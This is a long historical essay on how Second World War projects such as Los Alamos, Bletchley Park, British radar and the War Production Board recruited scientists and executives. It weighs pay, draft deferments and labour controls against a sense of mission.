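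Conant also set up a formal recruiting procedure after Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor in charge of Wilson's team, complained that Oppenheimer had taken the team without telling him. Conant first got permission from the head of a scientist's institution, and then Oppenheimer made his case to the scientist in person. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or Groves wrote to tell him how important it was that he make the sacrifice. Such a letter put some pressure on him, so his acceptance is weaker evidence of his own enthusiasm than an acceptance without one.

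Even so, by Seidel's count, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came. The other 18 were not necessarily indifferent to the mission. Lawrence refused to release Franz Kurie from Berkeley. John van Vleck, who had taken part in the Berkeley study of the bomb the summer before, could not get away from Harvard, even though Conant was its president. The University of Illinois kept Donald Kerst until August 1943. Many others would have come but had war commitments they could not break. Physicists were thus in high demand but less free to move than Groves supposed.

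Rabi did have a choice, and he stayed at the radar laboratory. At a planning meeting in March 1943, Oppenheimer reported that Rabi would not join but had offered half of his time "free of charge" for anything useful he could do. Rabi became an important consultant. His offer is the clearest case of a mission outweighing pay in the early records of Los Alamos, but he still would not leave a laboratory whose work he also thought important.

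Others joined and then left. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within a few months over Groves's policy of keeping each group ignorant of the others' work. Felix Bloch left to work on radar. At the same meeting in March, Oppenheimer warned that if the scientists handled secrecy badly, the Army would clamp down so hard that "a lot of us will leave". The second of the three tests is whether scientists had other options, and the senior ones clearly did. Their best alternatives were other war jobs, which paid on similar terms and also served a cause.

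### Rotblat's departure and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists who joined the laboratory from the end of 1943. He had justified working on the bomb to himself only as a way to deter Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he went back to Britain. The mission was decisive for him, because he left when his reason for the work disappeared, even though the physics and his colleagues were the same. He also had a private reason to return to Europe, since his wife had been trapped in Poland and he did not know what had happened to her.

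Hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the laboratory's scientific staff grew month by month until almost the end of the war. Its payroll for monthly salaried employees rose from about $160,000 in June 1944 to $175,000 in June 1945, even though the machinists moved to a separate hourly payroll during that time. If people had accepted any loss of pay and comfort only because they feared a German bomb, many should have left that spring.

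The scientists could have stayed after Germany surrendered for several reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the project still had a wartime purpose, though a different one. Rotblat, looking back in 1985, thought the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives or feared that leaving would harm their careers. The first test explosion also came on July 16, only ten weeks after the surrender, and few people abandon two years of work so close to the end. Their decision to stay that summer is therefore weak evidence of what kept them on the project.

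A better comparison comes from 1946, when Los Alamos needed staff for Operation Crossroads, a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that the tests were unpopular with scientists and that the laboratory had to offer a premium wage. Some of the premium was for going overseas. But during the war, the same laboratory had persuaded people to move to an isolated desert site for an indefinite period at roughly their existing salaries.

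## How much did the draft and wartime labor controls push scientists into war work?

For many young physicists, the alternative to war research was the Army rather than a better-paid job. Congress introduced conscription in September 1940, almost 15 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The agency that ran the draft, the Selective Service System, began by registering men aged 21 to 35. By the end of 1942 it had registered almost 30 million men aged 18 to 45, according to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war. A man whose civilian work was necessary could put off service through an occupational deferment. War laboratories could therefore attract young men with the prospect of deferment, as well as with mission and pay.

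For a man of draft age, the value of the outside option (V in the decision rule) depended on whether the Army would let him keep his civilian job:

V = dS + (1 − d)W

W is the value he puts on a year in an ordinary civilian job, S is the value he puts on a year of military service, and d is the chance that the Army would take him out of that civilian job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 24-year-old physicist has a civilian job worth $3,600 a year to him. A war laboratory offers him $3,000, moving there would cost him $300, and nothing else about it attracts him except possibly its mission. Without a draft, joining would leave him $900 worse off, so he joins only if the mission is worth at least that much to him. Now suppose that the Army has a three-in-four chance of taking him if he stays in his civilian job, and that he values a year of service at $1,000. The expected value of staying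 falls to $1,650, which is $1,050 less than the laboratory's offer after moving costs. He would join even if he cared nothing for the mission. The draft has the opposite effect on a man who is eager to fight. If he values a year of service at $5,000, the laboratory's offer is worth $1,950 less to him than staying.

### How a laboratory kept a man out of the Army

The example holds only if the laboratory could protect him from the draft, and that protection was never automatic. About 6,300 local boards decided who served, and the law forbade them to defer everyone in an occupation or at an institution. In May 1941, The Harvard Crimson reported that even when Harvard's own committee supported a student, his local board had full power to decide. One class of deferment lasted six months at most.

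Mathematicians were on a list of 149 critical occupations, which covered at most 400,000 men of military age. J. R. Kline (1943), in *A New Deferment Procedure for Mathematicians*, explained how the system worked for them that fall:

1. The employer sent the local board a form arguing that it needed the man.
2. If the board refused, there were ten days to appeal.
3. If nobody appealed, or the appeal failed, the board had to refer the case to the local office of the United States Employment Service and delay induction for 30 days.
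4. The office could certify that the man should stay where he was, or place him in another critical job, whose employer then had ten days to request a deferment.
5. If neither happened, the board could induct him.

Kline, the secretary of the American Mathematical Society, advised employers to appeal every refusal. The fourth step matters most for judging motive, because a mathematician could move to a different war job and still stay out of the Army. The draft pushed him toward war work in general, but he could still choose among employers who wanted him.

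Employers on secret projects had trouble with the first step because they could not explain what the man did. *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)* (Wellerstein 2012) describes OSRD officials writing cryptic letters to skeptical boards. One letter told a draft official in Missouri that a man was a "cyclotron engineer" on one of the office's most important projects. In September 1942 Norman Hilberry of the Chicago laboratory asked OSRD for help in keeping his young research assistants. He wrote that he needed them and that they knew enough to be useful to the enemy if captured. He added that he did not want the project to become "a safe haven for those who would dodge military service". His remark shows that he expected people to suspect this, but it does not show how many of his assistants were trying to avoid service.

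Wellerstein believes the problem had largely disappeared by October 1942, when General Groves in effect authorized automatic deferments, but the Manhattan District's personnel history suggests it continued. Blanket deferments remained illegal, and in the spring of 1943 contractors were still failing to get deferments for young scientists because secrecy prevented them from explaining the work. Groves personally supported 31 such cases.

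Otherwise the District stayed out of its contractors' draft problems and told them to hire men who had become fathers before Pearl Harbor, since the Army was not yet taking them. Draft boards began inducting those fathers in October 1943. On December 1 the District took over the deferment applications. It staffed a special office with people who had worked for Selective Service, and a board of three Army officers reviewed cases. The office told draft officials that the project was important without telling them what it was.

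### Stricter rules for younger men

In early 1944 the Army decided that it mainly needed young replacements for combat troops. According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, another chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history, 998,400 men under 26 then held occupational deferments, including farm workers. President Roosevelt ordered a review of them. From then on, a man's age largely determined how hard he was to defer:

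| Date | Rule for occupational deferments |
|---|---|
| January 1944 | Men under 22 need the personal approval of the state draft director |
| By May 1944 | Men under 26 need it too |
| February 1945 | Men under 30 must be "indispensable and irreplaceable"; men of 30 to 33 must be necessary to essential work; men of 34 to 37 need only be regularly engaged in it |

The last change came as the Army raised its monthly draft call from 60,000 men to 80,000 and then planned for 100,000 (History News Network, *Was Dwindling US Army Manpower a Factor in the Atom Bombing*). A plan that began on February 21, 1945, allowed sixteen agencies, including the Manhattan District, to certify deferment requests. The District had a quota of 6,000 and had certified more than 5,700 requests by the end of August.

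The Manhattan District had particular reason to seek draft deferments for young scientists. Industry already employed most of the experienced ones, and the bomb project's processes were so new that recent graduates were among the few people who could learn them. Between January and May 1944, the District obtained deferments for 566 scientists under 22.

From December 1943 to December 1946, 61,219 deferment applications for Manhattan Project workers were approved and sent to Selective Service. This figure is much larger than the number of scientists whom the project kept out of the Army, because it covers every kind of worker and includes 13,560 renewals. Another 14,904 applications were for men whom the Army had rejected or would accept only for limited service. The Manhattan District wanted deferments even for these men, so that it could threaten to stop supporting their deferments if they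 quit or stayed away from work.

Hardly any of the District's deferment requests can have failed in the end, although it counted only the requests it sent, not the draft boards' answers. Its records show that contractors lost only one draft-eligible employee they needed. The District's own policies prevented it from supporting deferments for another 209 needed men, but they returned to their jobs as soldiers or reservists. The District was reporting on its own success and had itself decided who was needed. Even so, a job on the project nearly guaranteed that a young scientist the District wanted would not be sent into combat.

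### The Special Engineer Detachment

The Army set up the Special Engineer Detachment on May 22, 1943, so that the Manhattan Project could get its technical employees back after they were inducted. The detachment began with 334 enlisted men. That fall, recruiters started looking for draftable men at universities and colleges, according to *The Special Engineer Detachment at Oak Ridge* (2011). They also searched Army camps and the Army's college training program. By the bombing of Hiroshima, the project had individually selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical soldiers. Their average score on the Army's classification test was the highest of any unit, according to Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

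These men did much the same work as civilians, at Army pay. The District wanted to keep them under military control and feared that wartime discharges would cause resentment, so it did not discharge them to take civilian jobs. At Los Alamos, where 42 percent of the laboratory was in uniform, their terms were worse in other ways too. They could not bring their families, and their first commander refused to let the laboratory hire their wives. Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* recounts that George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, threatened to resign over their treatment.

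About 29 percent of the detachment's men at Los Alamos had college degrees, and most were engineers. Since the Army assigned them there, their presence doesn't show that they cared about the mission. Many other enlisted men tried to transfer into the detachment before the Army revealed what the project was, so the bomb cannot have attracted them. They may have envied its relaxed discipline and quick promotion, since two-thirds of its men were sergeants or higher.

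Purpose affected how hard some of the soldiers worked. Richard Feynman, a young physicist who supervised soldiers running calculating machines, persuaded Oppenheimer to let him tell them what the numbers were for. He recalled a "complete transformation", after which they worked at night and invented better methods. This is one supervisor's memory, but the men's pay and legal position had not changed, so the new knowledge is the most likely cause. It also gave them an interesting problem to solve, so a sense of mission may not fully explain the change.

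### Controls on jobs and wages

The government also tried to direct civilians, beginning with a list called the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. In January 1941, Roosevelt thanked the Roster's director, Leonard Carmichael, for a questionnaire and praised his plan for a punch-card index of American scientists, in a letter that appears in Swann Galleries' *Punch Card Index*. The Roster had no power to assign scientists to jobs, but it helped the Manhattan District find qualified men who were already in uniform, and employment offices could consult it about deferments.

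*Allocating Labor Supply* concludes that certificates of availability probably stopped few people who really wanted to move. A worker who left an essential job needed a certificate from his employer or the Employment Service before another essential employer would hire him. At the Manhattan District, a worker who left without one was supposed to wait 60 days for a new job. But the system relied on employers' cooperation, and officials rarely refused a certificate. In November 1943 they turned down 2.3 percent of requests in the San Francisco Bay area and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles.

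Hiring priorities had more effect, mainly on manual workers. The District had the top priority, so employment offices sent suitable applicants to it before offering them any other job. The War Manpower Commission, the civilian labor agency, also made other war employers release machinists and toolmakers to the project over their protests. Scientists usually came through university contracts or by agreement with their employers.

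Wage controls limited how far employers could outbid one another. Earlier voluntary agreements not to poach workers had tended to collapse as labor grew scarce. Once the controls were in place, the District's contractors generally needed a War Department agency's approval for their wage schedules. Raises also had to stay within the "Little Steel" formula, which capped general wage increases at about 15 percent above January 1941 levels. Officials could make exceptions, as they did for the university scientists. The limits probably hindered employers trying to lure away mechanics more than laboratories trying to hire physicists.

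The draft was the strongest control on changing jobs. From December 1944, a man with an occupational deferment who quit without his local board's consent risked immediate induction. By the end of June 1945, the Army had inducted about 45,000 men this way, relaxing its physical standards to do so. It then usually offered them their old jobs back as reservists, and few declined. The rule gave young men on the Manhattan Project one more reason to stay through the summer of 1945. Congress never passed a national service law, which would have let the government direct other adults into war jobs.

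### The people the draft could not reach

The draft does little to explain why senior scientists joined. Most of the leading physicists were already involved in OSRD research by October 1941, when registration still stopped at age 35, and most of them were probably older than that. The organizers of OSRD and the directors of its large laboratories faced little risk of being drafted. Groves also complained that the scientists he wanted could choose their jobs freely, which would have been an odd complaint if they had been facing induction.

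Women were not subject to the draft either. Hilberry tried to replace his assistants with women who had physics degrees, but found very few who were qualified. He also doubted that a young woman could direct crews of high school boys, so prejudice may have narrowed his search. The draft law covered certain resident aliens, so refugees were not automatically exempt. The British scientists at Los Alamos came under their own government's controls.

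The draft therefore gave fit men in their early twenties a strong reason to take and keep war research jobs, but had little influence on the professors who recruited them. It cannot explain why a young man chose one war laboratory over another if both could get him deferred. He might also have taken such a job without the draft, since many young physicists were following their teachers and wanted to defeat Germany.

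The draft also took people out of science. Stone (2026), in *'The Danger Lies in the Future'*, cites a 1947 report to President Truman in which his adviser John Steelman estimated that the country had 90,000 fewer science graduates and 5,000 fewer science doctorates than prewar trends would have produced. Many of the missing graduates had joined the armed forces instead of enrolling in college.

### Deferments in Korea and Vietnam

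That shortage changed draft policy. M. H. Trytten, who directed the National Research Council's office for scientific personnel, argued that training a scientist took about twelve years from the start of high school and that the draft should not interrupt it. By September 1950, with the Korean War under way, Selective Service was calling 50,000 men a month but had not issued specific rules on occupational deferments, according to Physics Today's *Physicists and Military Mobilization* (1950). Conant opposed Trytten's plan to protect students' training as elitist and wanted young men to serve before college, but Truman adopted the plan in March 1951.

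Full-time students could now qualify for deferment by scoring at least 70 on a national test or by ranking high enough in their class. The rules favored no subject, but in the first round 68 percent of engineering freshmen passed the test, compared with 48 percent in general arts and 27 percent in education. After graduation, a local board could extend a man's deferment if it judged his job essential, which was more likely for an engineer than for a literature graduate.

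Stone argues that these advantages steered young men into science. Her most direct evidence is the case of the historian Joel Spring, who gave up history for a mathematics degree in the 1950s, partly to avoid military service. But Spring also mentioned scholarship money and pressure to serve the national interest, and science graduates were getting very good salary offers. The test results may simply mean that students who were good at mathematics chose engineering. The draft probably influenced some students' choice of subject, but this evidence cannot show how many.

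By the Vietnam War, Selective Service was openly using deferments to influence careers. In a 1965 memorandum on what it called "channeling", the agency asserted that many young scientists and engineers would not stay in defense jobs without occupational deferments. Because the agency was defending its own program, the memorandum is good evidence of its intent but weak evidence of the size of the effect. *Going to College to Avoid the Draft* (Card and Lemieux, 2001) estimates that draft avoidance raised college attendance by four to six percentage points in the late 1960s. Some young men probably took or kept engineering jobs for the same reason. Apollo's contractors were employing young engineers in those years, and local draft boards could defer those whose work they considered essential, so engineers who stayed may have been motivated by the Moon program, fear of Vietnam, or both. President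 Nixon ended new occupational deferments in April 1970.

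## How did Britain recruit mathematicians and physicists for codebreaking and radar?

Britain employed many of its wartime codebreakers and radar scientists directly, as temporary civil servants or in uniform, while the American OSRD mostly paid universities and companies to employ its scientists. British recruiters started before the war and found their first people much as the Americans did, through academics who knew one another.

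### Denniston's university contacts

The Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), founded in 1919 with 53 staff, handled Britain's codebreaking. In August 1939 it moved from London to Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire. Its head, Alastair Denniston, had worked in the Admiralty's codebreaking office during the First World War, when that office drew most of its staff from the universities.

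Denniston went back to the universities for recruits. *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) describes his letters to C. E. D. Peters, an Oxford official. In 1932 Denniston asked Peters to look out for likely candidates. In 1935, when Britain and Italy were at odds over Abyssinia, he warned that he might need trustworthy men who knew Italian. He added that a good many dons (college teachers) had offered to do such work in the First World War.

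Another veteran of the Admiralty office went through the staff and student lists of Oxford and Cambridge, according to Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022). Recruiters asked Dennis Babbage, a fellow of Magdalene College, Cambridge, to do secret work for the Foreign Office if war came. He attended a training session in London before the war and arrived at Bletchley in January 1940. Some recruits then brought in others. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, recruited his own students, including Joan Clarke and John Herivel, who both became well-known codebreakers.

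Denniston hardly looked beyond these circles. In 1938 he was reluctant to tell London University about vacancies, partly because its last few candidates had been unsatisfactory. He did not contact the women's colleges about one post because GC&CS already had a good female candidate. In 1937 the agency turned down a man of 33 as too old. It had recruited mathematicians since at least 1929 (Smith, 2021, *Bletchley Park and Big Science*), but Denniston still thought classicists were among his ablest people.

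As a result, GC&CS entered the war with only about 200 staff. It had also largely given up on the advanced versions of Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine, until it learned that Polish codebreakers had broken them for a time. Alan Turing, another Cambridge mathematician, arrived in September 1939, the same month as Welchman. He worked with Dilly Knox, the agency's senior codebreaker, and the problem of the German Navy's Enigma intrigued him, according to *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*. Turing designed a machine called the bombe to attack Enigma, and Welchman improved it. Since the problem itself attracted Turing, it is hard to tell how much the cause mattered to him.

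### What the government paid them

An emergency list from September 1939 named 72 people whom GC&CS could call on. It put the men down for £600 a year, or their existing pay if they were in the armed forces. These are the salaries recorded for several kinds of recruit:

| Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Man on the codebreakers' emergency list, 1939 | £600 |
| Fiona Ede, one of two women on the main list, 1939 | £450 |
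| Junior scientific officer in radar, 1939 | £300 |
| Woman employed as a Temporary Junior Assistant, 1941 | £260–350 |
| Woman employed as a linguist, 1941 | £156–195 |
| Woman employed as a Temporary Assistant, proposed 1941 | £150–240 |

£600 was only $2,400 at the wartime exchange rate of about $4 to the pound, but American salaries were generally higher, so it is better to compare it with British pay. Smith calls £600 generous. The radar salary of £300 comes from Bernard Lovell, a young physicist from Manchester, who told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that it had seemed "quite a lot of money". This is weak evidence for the first test, whether the pay was lower, because it leaves out what each man had earned at his university. A Cambridge fellow might also lose free rooms and meals. Still, neither salary looks like much of a sacrifice for a young academic.

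The American laboratories usually matched a professor's previous income. Britain paid recruits by grade, on terms that were worse for women. The last row of the table covers women with honours degrees, or similar qualifications, who did cryptographic, research or mathematical work. They were often younger than the dons on the emergency list, which may explain part of the difference in pay, but Ede's £450 suggests that sex mattered too. We can infer little about her motives from her acceptance of the job. If she and a man on the list had identical alternatives, she would have had to value the rest of the job at £150 a year more than he did, but other employers also paid women less, so her alternatives were probably worth less than his.

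### Cockcroft and the radar stations

British radar research began in 1935 under Henry Tizard's air defence committee. The first experimental transmitter stood at Orfordness on the East Anglian coast, and in 1936 the small research group moved to nearby Bawdsey Manor, according to the University of Manchester's *Telecommunications Research Establishment (T.R.E)*.

John Cockcroft was the group's most useful ally at the universities. He had split the atom with Ernest Walton in 1932, and before the war he was running the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department. In 1938 a senior scientist trusted him with the military secret of radar, though accounts differ on who it was. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), it was Tizard, over lunch at the Athenaeum, a London club. According to Purbeck Radar, a local history site, it was the radar pioneer Robert Watson Watt,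 who also persuaded Cockcroft to release his most senior researcher, W. B. Lewis, to manage the research program at Bawdsey.

In July and August 1939, Cockcroft arranged for about 80 researchers from the Cavendish and other universities to visit Chain Home, the line of radar stations along the east and south coasts, to learn how the equipment worked so they could look after it if war came. Lovell, one of the scientists who trained this way, told Web of Stories that he saw the 300-foot masts at Bawdsey, watched a mock raid by a French squadron near London, and then went to a station in Yorkshire for more training.

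Britain's recruitment of physicists for radar was probably the best timed of the British and American efforts. When Britain declared war in September 1939, dozens of physicists already knew what radar was for and what was wrong with it. The MIT Radiation Laboratory recruited its first physicists more than a year later, though still before the United States entered the war.

Lovell had been studying cosmic-ray showers in Manchester, and when he saw unexplained radar echoes he wondered whether the showers were causing them. He forgot about the idea when the war began. Cockcroft's visitors had come to prepare for war, but physicists could also find equipment there that no university owned.

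Meanwhile, universities had less to offer physicists. In *Prof. A. P. French*, French recalled that activity at the Cavendish fell sharply as its best-known physicists left for defence research, above all radar. G. F. C. Searle, who was about 80, came out of retirement on his own initiative to run the first-year laboratory classes. Physicists who stayed faced more teaching in a half-empty laboratory, so the first departures gave others less reason to stay, whatever they thought of the cause.

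### The Telecommunications Research Establishment

Bawdsey was an obvious target for bombers. A. P. Rowe, who headed the group from 1938 to 1945, wrote that packing cases stood ready beside the laboratories there on September 1, 1939, in a passage quoted in *Memoirs of a Boffin*. The main group went to Dundee in Scotland, a move Lovell called a "gorgeous error". Lovell went to an airfield near Perth to work on airborne radar under E. G. Bowen. The group moved again in May 1940, to Worth Matravers on the south coast, and around May 1942 to Malvern in the west of England. By then it was called the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE).

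Rowe kept a steel board in his office with a magnetic nameplate for each member of the scientific and technical staff. As the establishment grew, junior members had to be left off, according to Purbeck Radar's *TRE Staff Lists*.

Rowe also held open meetings at TRE, which his staff called "Sunday Soviets", where senior officers and officials discussed the problems of the air war with its scientists. Even quite junior scientists could speak as freely as anyone else. Purbeck Radar considers these meetings key to cooperation between the scientists and the military. They probably also made both the mission and the rest of the job more attractive, because a physicist of 25 could hear from an air marshal what his equipment was needed for and tell the marshal why he was wrong. Los Alamos scientists could not easily do this with General Groves. However, Rowe's decisions were not always popular, and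 Bowen complained about how little support he had received in 1938, according to Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'*.

### The Central Register and the power to direct people

Recruiters could find the first hundred people through personal contacts, but the government needed a list if it was to use every scientist in the country. In 1939 the Ministry of Labour began compiling the Central Register of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications, with help from the Royal Society and the professional institutions. The American National Roster of 1940 served the same purpose.

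Conscription covered men aged 18 to 41 from the first day of the war. A schedule of reserved occupations exempted men in listed jobs if they were above the age set for their job. A British engineer could look up whether he was exempt, while an American had to wait for his draft board. The exemption also kept out men who wanted to serve. Ken McConnell, an electrical engineer in a reserved occupation, could not volunteer for the Royal Air Force (RAF) until after the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940. He serviced aircraft for two years before the RAF picked him for secret work and set him a difficult examination.

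From May 1940 the Minister of Labour could also direct anyone in the country to do any work they were capable of, a power Congress never gave the American government. Smith found that the ministry's recruiters had instructions to make good candidates for Bletchley attend an interview, using Defence Regulation 80B if necessary, and to put forward qualified people even if they did not wish to be considered.

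These instructions matter for the second test, whether the scientists had other options. From 1940, the fact that a British mathematician took a war job is much weaker evidence that he wanted it than the same fact would be for an American professor. This doesn't show that officials forced many people. A desk job that nobody could describe had little appeal compared with the armed forces, and the recruiters may only have wanted a chance to explain, as far as secrecy allowed, why it was worth taking. People who agreed to serve before the war, such as Babbage, are better evidence that the mission attracted recruits, because nobody could compel them to agree.

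Official recruiters could also send people to the wrong place. Derek Taunt finished his mathematics degree at Cambridge in 1939, and the number theorist G. H. Hardy accepted him as a research student. Taunt registered with a recruiting board, which assigned him to ballistics, and he only later became a codebreaker at Bletchley.

### The letter to Churchill

By the autumn of 1941, Bletchley Park had its mathematicians but was short of typists. On October 21, Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry went over the heads of their superiors and wrote to the Prime Minister, who had visited them a few weeks before. The text is in Turing, Welchman and colleagues (2004), in *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)*. They wrote that they had tried the normal channels for months. Their main requests were small:

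- The section that ran punched-card machines had stopped working nights, which delayed the breaking of naval Enigma by at least twelve hours every day. It immediately needed about twenty untrained women clerks.
- Since May, the section on army and air force Enigma had been unable to decode all its intercepts from the Middle East. It needed about twenty trained typists.
- In July someone had promised them members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, to test the bombes' results. None had come, and staff with other work to do were doing the tests.

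They also warned that skilled men at Bletchley and at the company that built the bombes, who had been exempt from military service, could now be called up.

Milner-Barry took the letter to 10 Downing Street by taxi. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to make sure the codebreakers had everything they wanted "on extreme priority" and to report back. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* shows Ismay replying on November 18 that he had instructed the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty and that the staff were arriving very rapidly. Milner-Barry remembered that things began to improve almost from the day he delivered the letter.

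The four men blamed the shortage on the difficulty of convincing outside authorities that such a small, secret section was important. Anyone's motives had little to do with it, since nobody could have told a typist what Bletchley was for. The Manhattan Project had the same trouble convincing American draft boards. Officials can take a mission into account only if they know about it, and in Bletchley's case the Prime Minister had to tell them.

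The letter also hurt Denniston, though it did not criticize him by name. He lost control of Bletchley in February 1942 and moved to London to run a smaller section. Smith attributes this to the staff shortages and a long quarrel over who could use the few bombes. The Bletchley Park museum considers his university recruiting in 1938 and 1939 perhaps his greatest contribution to Bletchley's success. He was good at finding scholars through friends, but by 1942 Bletchley needed thousands of people to run machines.

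### From dons to Wrens

In December 1941 Parliament extended conscription to more people, including single women in their twenties. Nigel de Grey, one of Bletchley's senior managers, wrote that as national recruiting became more methodical, the old approach through the universities clashed with the proper authorities and brought in fewer people. GC&CS began to search other universities, the civil service and the armed forces.

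Most of the new staff at Bletchley Park came from the armed services. The number of Wrens rose from 159 in March 1942 to 1,874 in December 1943 and peaked at 2,546 in the winter of 1944. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock. The Women's Auxiliary Air Force, which operated much of the communications equipment, grew from 162 women there in March 1942 to 1,553 in December 1944. By January 1945, 5,599 of the 8,955 people at Bletchley Park came from the services.

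These women did not know what Bletchley's mission was, so they could not have come for it. Many had told the services that they were willing to do "special duties". Some Wrens had joined the Navy hoping to go to sea. They may well have joined up out of patriotism, but the services sent them to Bletchley.

Women reached the codebreaking sections too, often through the same sort of contacts as men. Milner-Barry's sister was vice-principal of Newnham, a women's college at Cambridge, and he recruited several graduates through her. But women rarely held senior posts. The roll of people who worked at Bletchley lists about 11 percent of the men as Temporary Senior Assistants, compared with 1 percent of the women.

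Civil servants generally earned less than service personnel who did identical work, a problem the managers never solved. Promotion helped the lower ranks. For example, Asa Briggs, later a historian, joined the Army from Cambridge as a private in 1941 and moved to Bletchley in 1942. Although his work did not involve drilling troops, he soon became a regimental sergeant major.

### Could they leave?

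The third test, whether people stayed once the urgency ended, is hard to apply to Bletchley because they could not leave during the war. Donald Michie, who later became a pioneer of artificial intelligence, attended a briefing in civilian clothes and felt the contempt of the servicewomen who filled the room. His father then asked whether he had considered active service. Michie requested a transfer to the North African desert, but he knew too much for the Army to risk his capture, and his colonel told him to return to duty and never raise the matter again.

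Michie wanted to leave because of the war. Patriotism could be a reason for a young man to go and fight, especially when he could tell nobody what he did. A headmaster wrote to one of Welchman's staff that he was a disgrace to his old school. In the decision rule, the war raised the value of both the mission and Michie's outside option. The recruiters could not correct this by advertising the work's importance.

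Bletchley and its British outstations had about 8,900 staff in early May 1945, as the war in Europe ended, and about 5,900 just over three months later. The agency needed fewer people, so the fall does not show how many chose to leave. Some senior staff stayed and made a career of intelligence work. Eric Jones, a textile executive brought in as a manager, became director of the agency's successor, GCHQ, in 1952. Turing left codebreaking in 1945 for the National Physical Laboratory, also a government body. Rowe left radar and became vice-chancellor of Adelaide University in 1948.

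Ministers looked beyond wartime feeling to keep the government supplied with scientists. In December 1944, Sir John Anderson told Parliament that officials had reviewed the pay, conditions and prospects of government scientists and made proposals that he believed would attract highly qualified people after the war (Hansard, *civil service scientific staff*). The codebreakers' employers had the same concern, and in the last months of 1945 two senior civil servants were corresponding about the size, structure and pay of the peacetime agency, according to Schaefer (2024), in *Recruitment in 1945 and 'Peculiar Personal Characteristics'*.

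## Why did business executives work for a dollar a year?

Most dollar-a-year men could afford to work for a dollar because their companies kept paying their salaries. As TIME put it in 1942, they took the government's symbolic dollar while "still drawing industry's thousands". The executives usually gave up little income, but their employers lost their work.

### Why the government paid a dollar at all

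In 1884 Congress barred federal agencies from accepting voluntary service. Some employees had worked extra hours without pay and later asked Congress for the money, and Congress wanted to control what it owed. An executive who accepted a salary of one dollar a year was a paid employee with an agreed wage, so he could not bill the government for more afterward.

The dollar was convenient but not necessary. In 1913 the Attorney General decided that the ban did not cover people who agreed in advance to serve for nothing, so agencies could also appoint people "without compensation". In the Second World War they used both kinds of appointment.

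The name comes from the First World War, when executives worked on these terms for the Council of National Defense. According to EBSCO, the council could only advise, and many of its most capable men served part-time. After the United States entered the war in 1917, the council had to direct industry, and it tried to coordinate Army and Navy purchases. Executives who had come to advise were now close to decisions about which companies would sell to the government.

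The same thing happened on a larger scale in 1942. On January 13, five weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt announced that Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, would head a new War Production Board (WPB). The board received the President's powers over industry, raw materials, factories and rationing, according to the government history of the war on ibiblio. Nelson held these powers himself, and the board members only advised him. He needed people who knew how each industry worked, and most of them were employed in those industries.

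### Who made the sacrifice?

Suppose an executive earns $30,000 a year at his company, and living in Washington would cost him an extra $2,000 a year. The top professional grade in the civil service started at $8,000, so he would be $24,000 worse off on a government salary. If nothing but the mission attracted him to the job, he would go only if the mission was worth at least that much to him. If his company kept paying him, he would be only about $2,000 worse off. And if he also expected his Washington contacts to be worth $3,000 a year to his career, he would go even if he cared nothing for the mission.

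The company must also decide whether to lend the executive to the government. Suppose his work is worth $35,000 a year to the company. If it lends him, it loses that work and still pays his salary. Its directors might agree to this because they want to help win the war, want the public's goodwill, or expect to benefit from having a friend at the agency that allocates steel. The first motive is a sense of mission, but it is the directors' motive rather than the executive's.

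With scientists on leave from universities, by contrast, the government bore the cost.

The government saved a modest amount. In 1943 the WPB had an average of about 880 dollar-a-year and unpaid staff. Paying each $8,000 would have cost about $7 million, or 11 percent of what the board spent on salaries that year. The government could probably have found the money, but the difficulty was that a man earning several times as much might not accept $8,000.

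### How many served, and when they left

The WPB's employment figures, also on ibiblio, start in January 1943 and give monthly totals that combine dollar-a-year men with people who served without pay. The highest total is 945, in March 1943, though the board may have had more in 1942.

| Month | All WPB staff | Dollar-a-year and unpaid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1943 | 22,226 | 945 | 4.3% |
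| December 1943 | 17,641 | 796 | 4.5% |
| July 1944 | 15,632 | 686 | 4.4% |
| October 1944 | 13,960 | 507 | 3.6% |
| December 1944 | 12,776 | 533 | 4.2% |

Until the summer of 1944, the dollar-a-year men left no faster than the War Production Board's salaried staff. Between July and October their number fell by 26 percent, while the whole staff shrank by 11 percent. The Allies liberated Paris in those months, and the board announced that it would allow almost unrestricted civilian production once Germany was beaten.

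That is roughly what one would expect if mission had kept them there and victory now seemed close. But companies were also preparing to make civilian goods again and may have wanted their executives back. The board's leadership also changed on August 24, when Nelson left on a mission to China and his deputy, Charles E. Wilson, resigned. Some men may have followed the chiefs who had recruited them.

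### The dispute of January 1942

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri who had once owned a small business, had been suspicious of the arrangement from the start of the defense buildup. In February 1941 he warned the Senate against awarding contracts in ways that made "the big men bigger", and in March the Senate created a committee under him to investigate defense contracts. The committee's reports of waste helped push Roosevelt to create the WPB, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

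The committee then argued that executives running the new board could not judge impartially what the government should order, or from whom, if their salaries came from companies seeking those orders. On this view, anyone with power over industry should work only for the government and draw a government salary.

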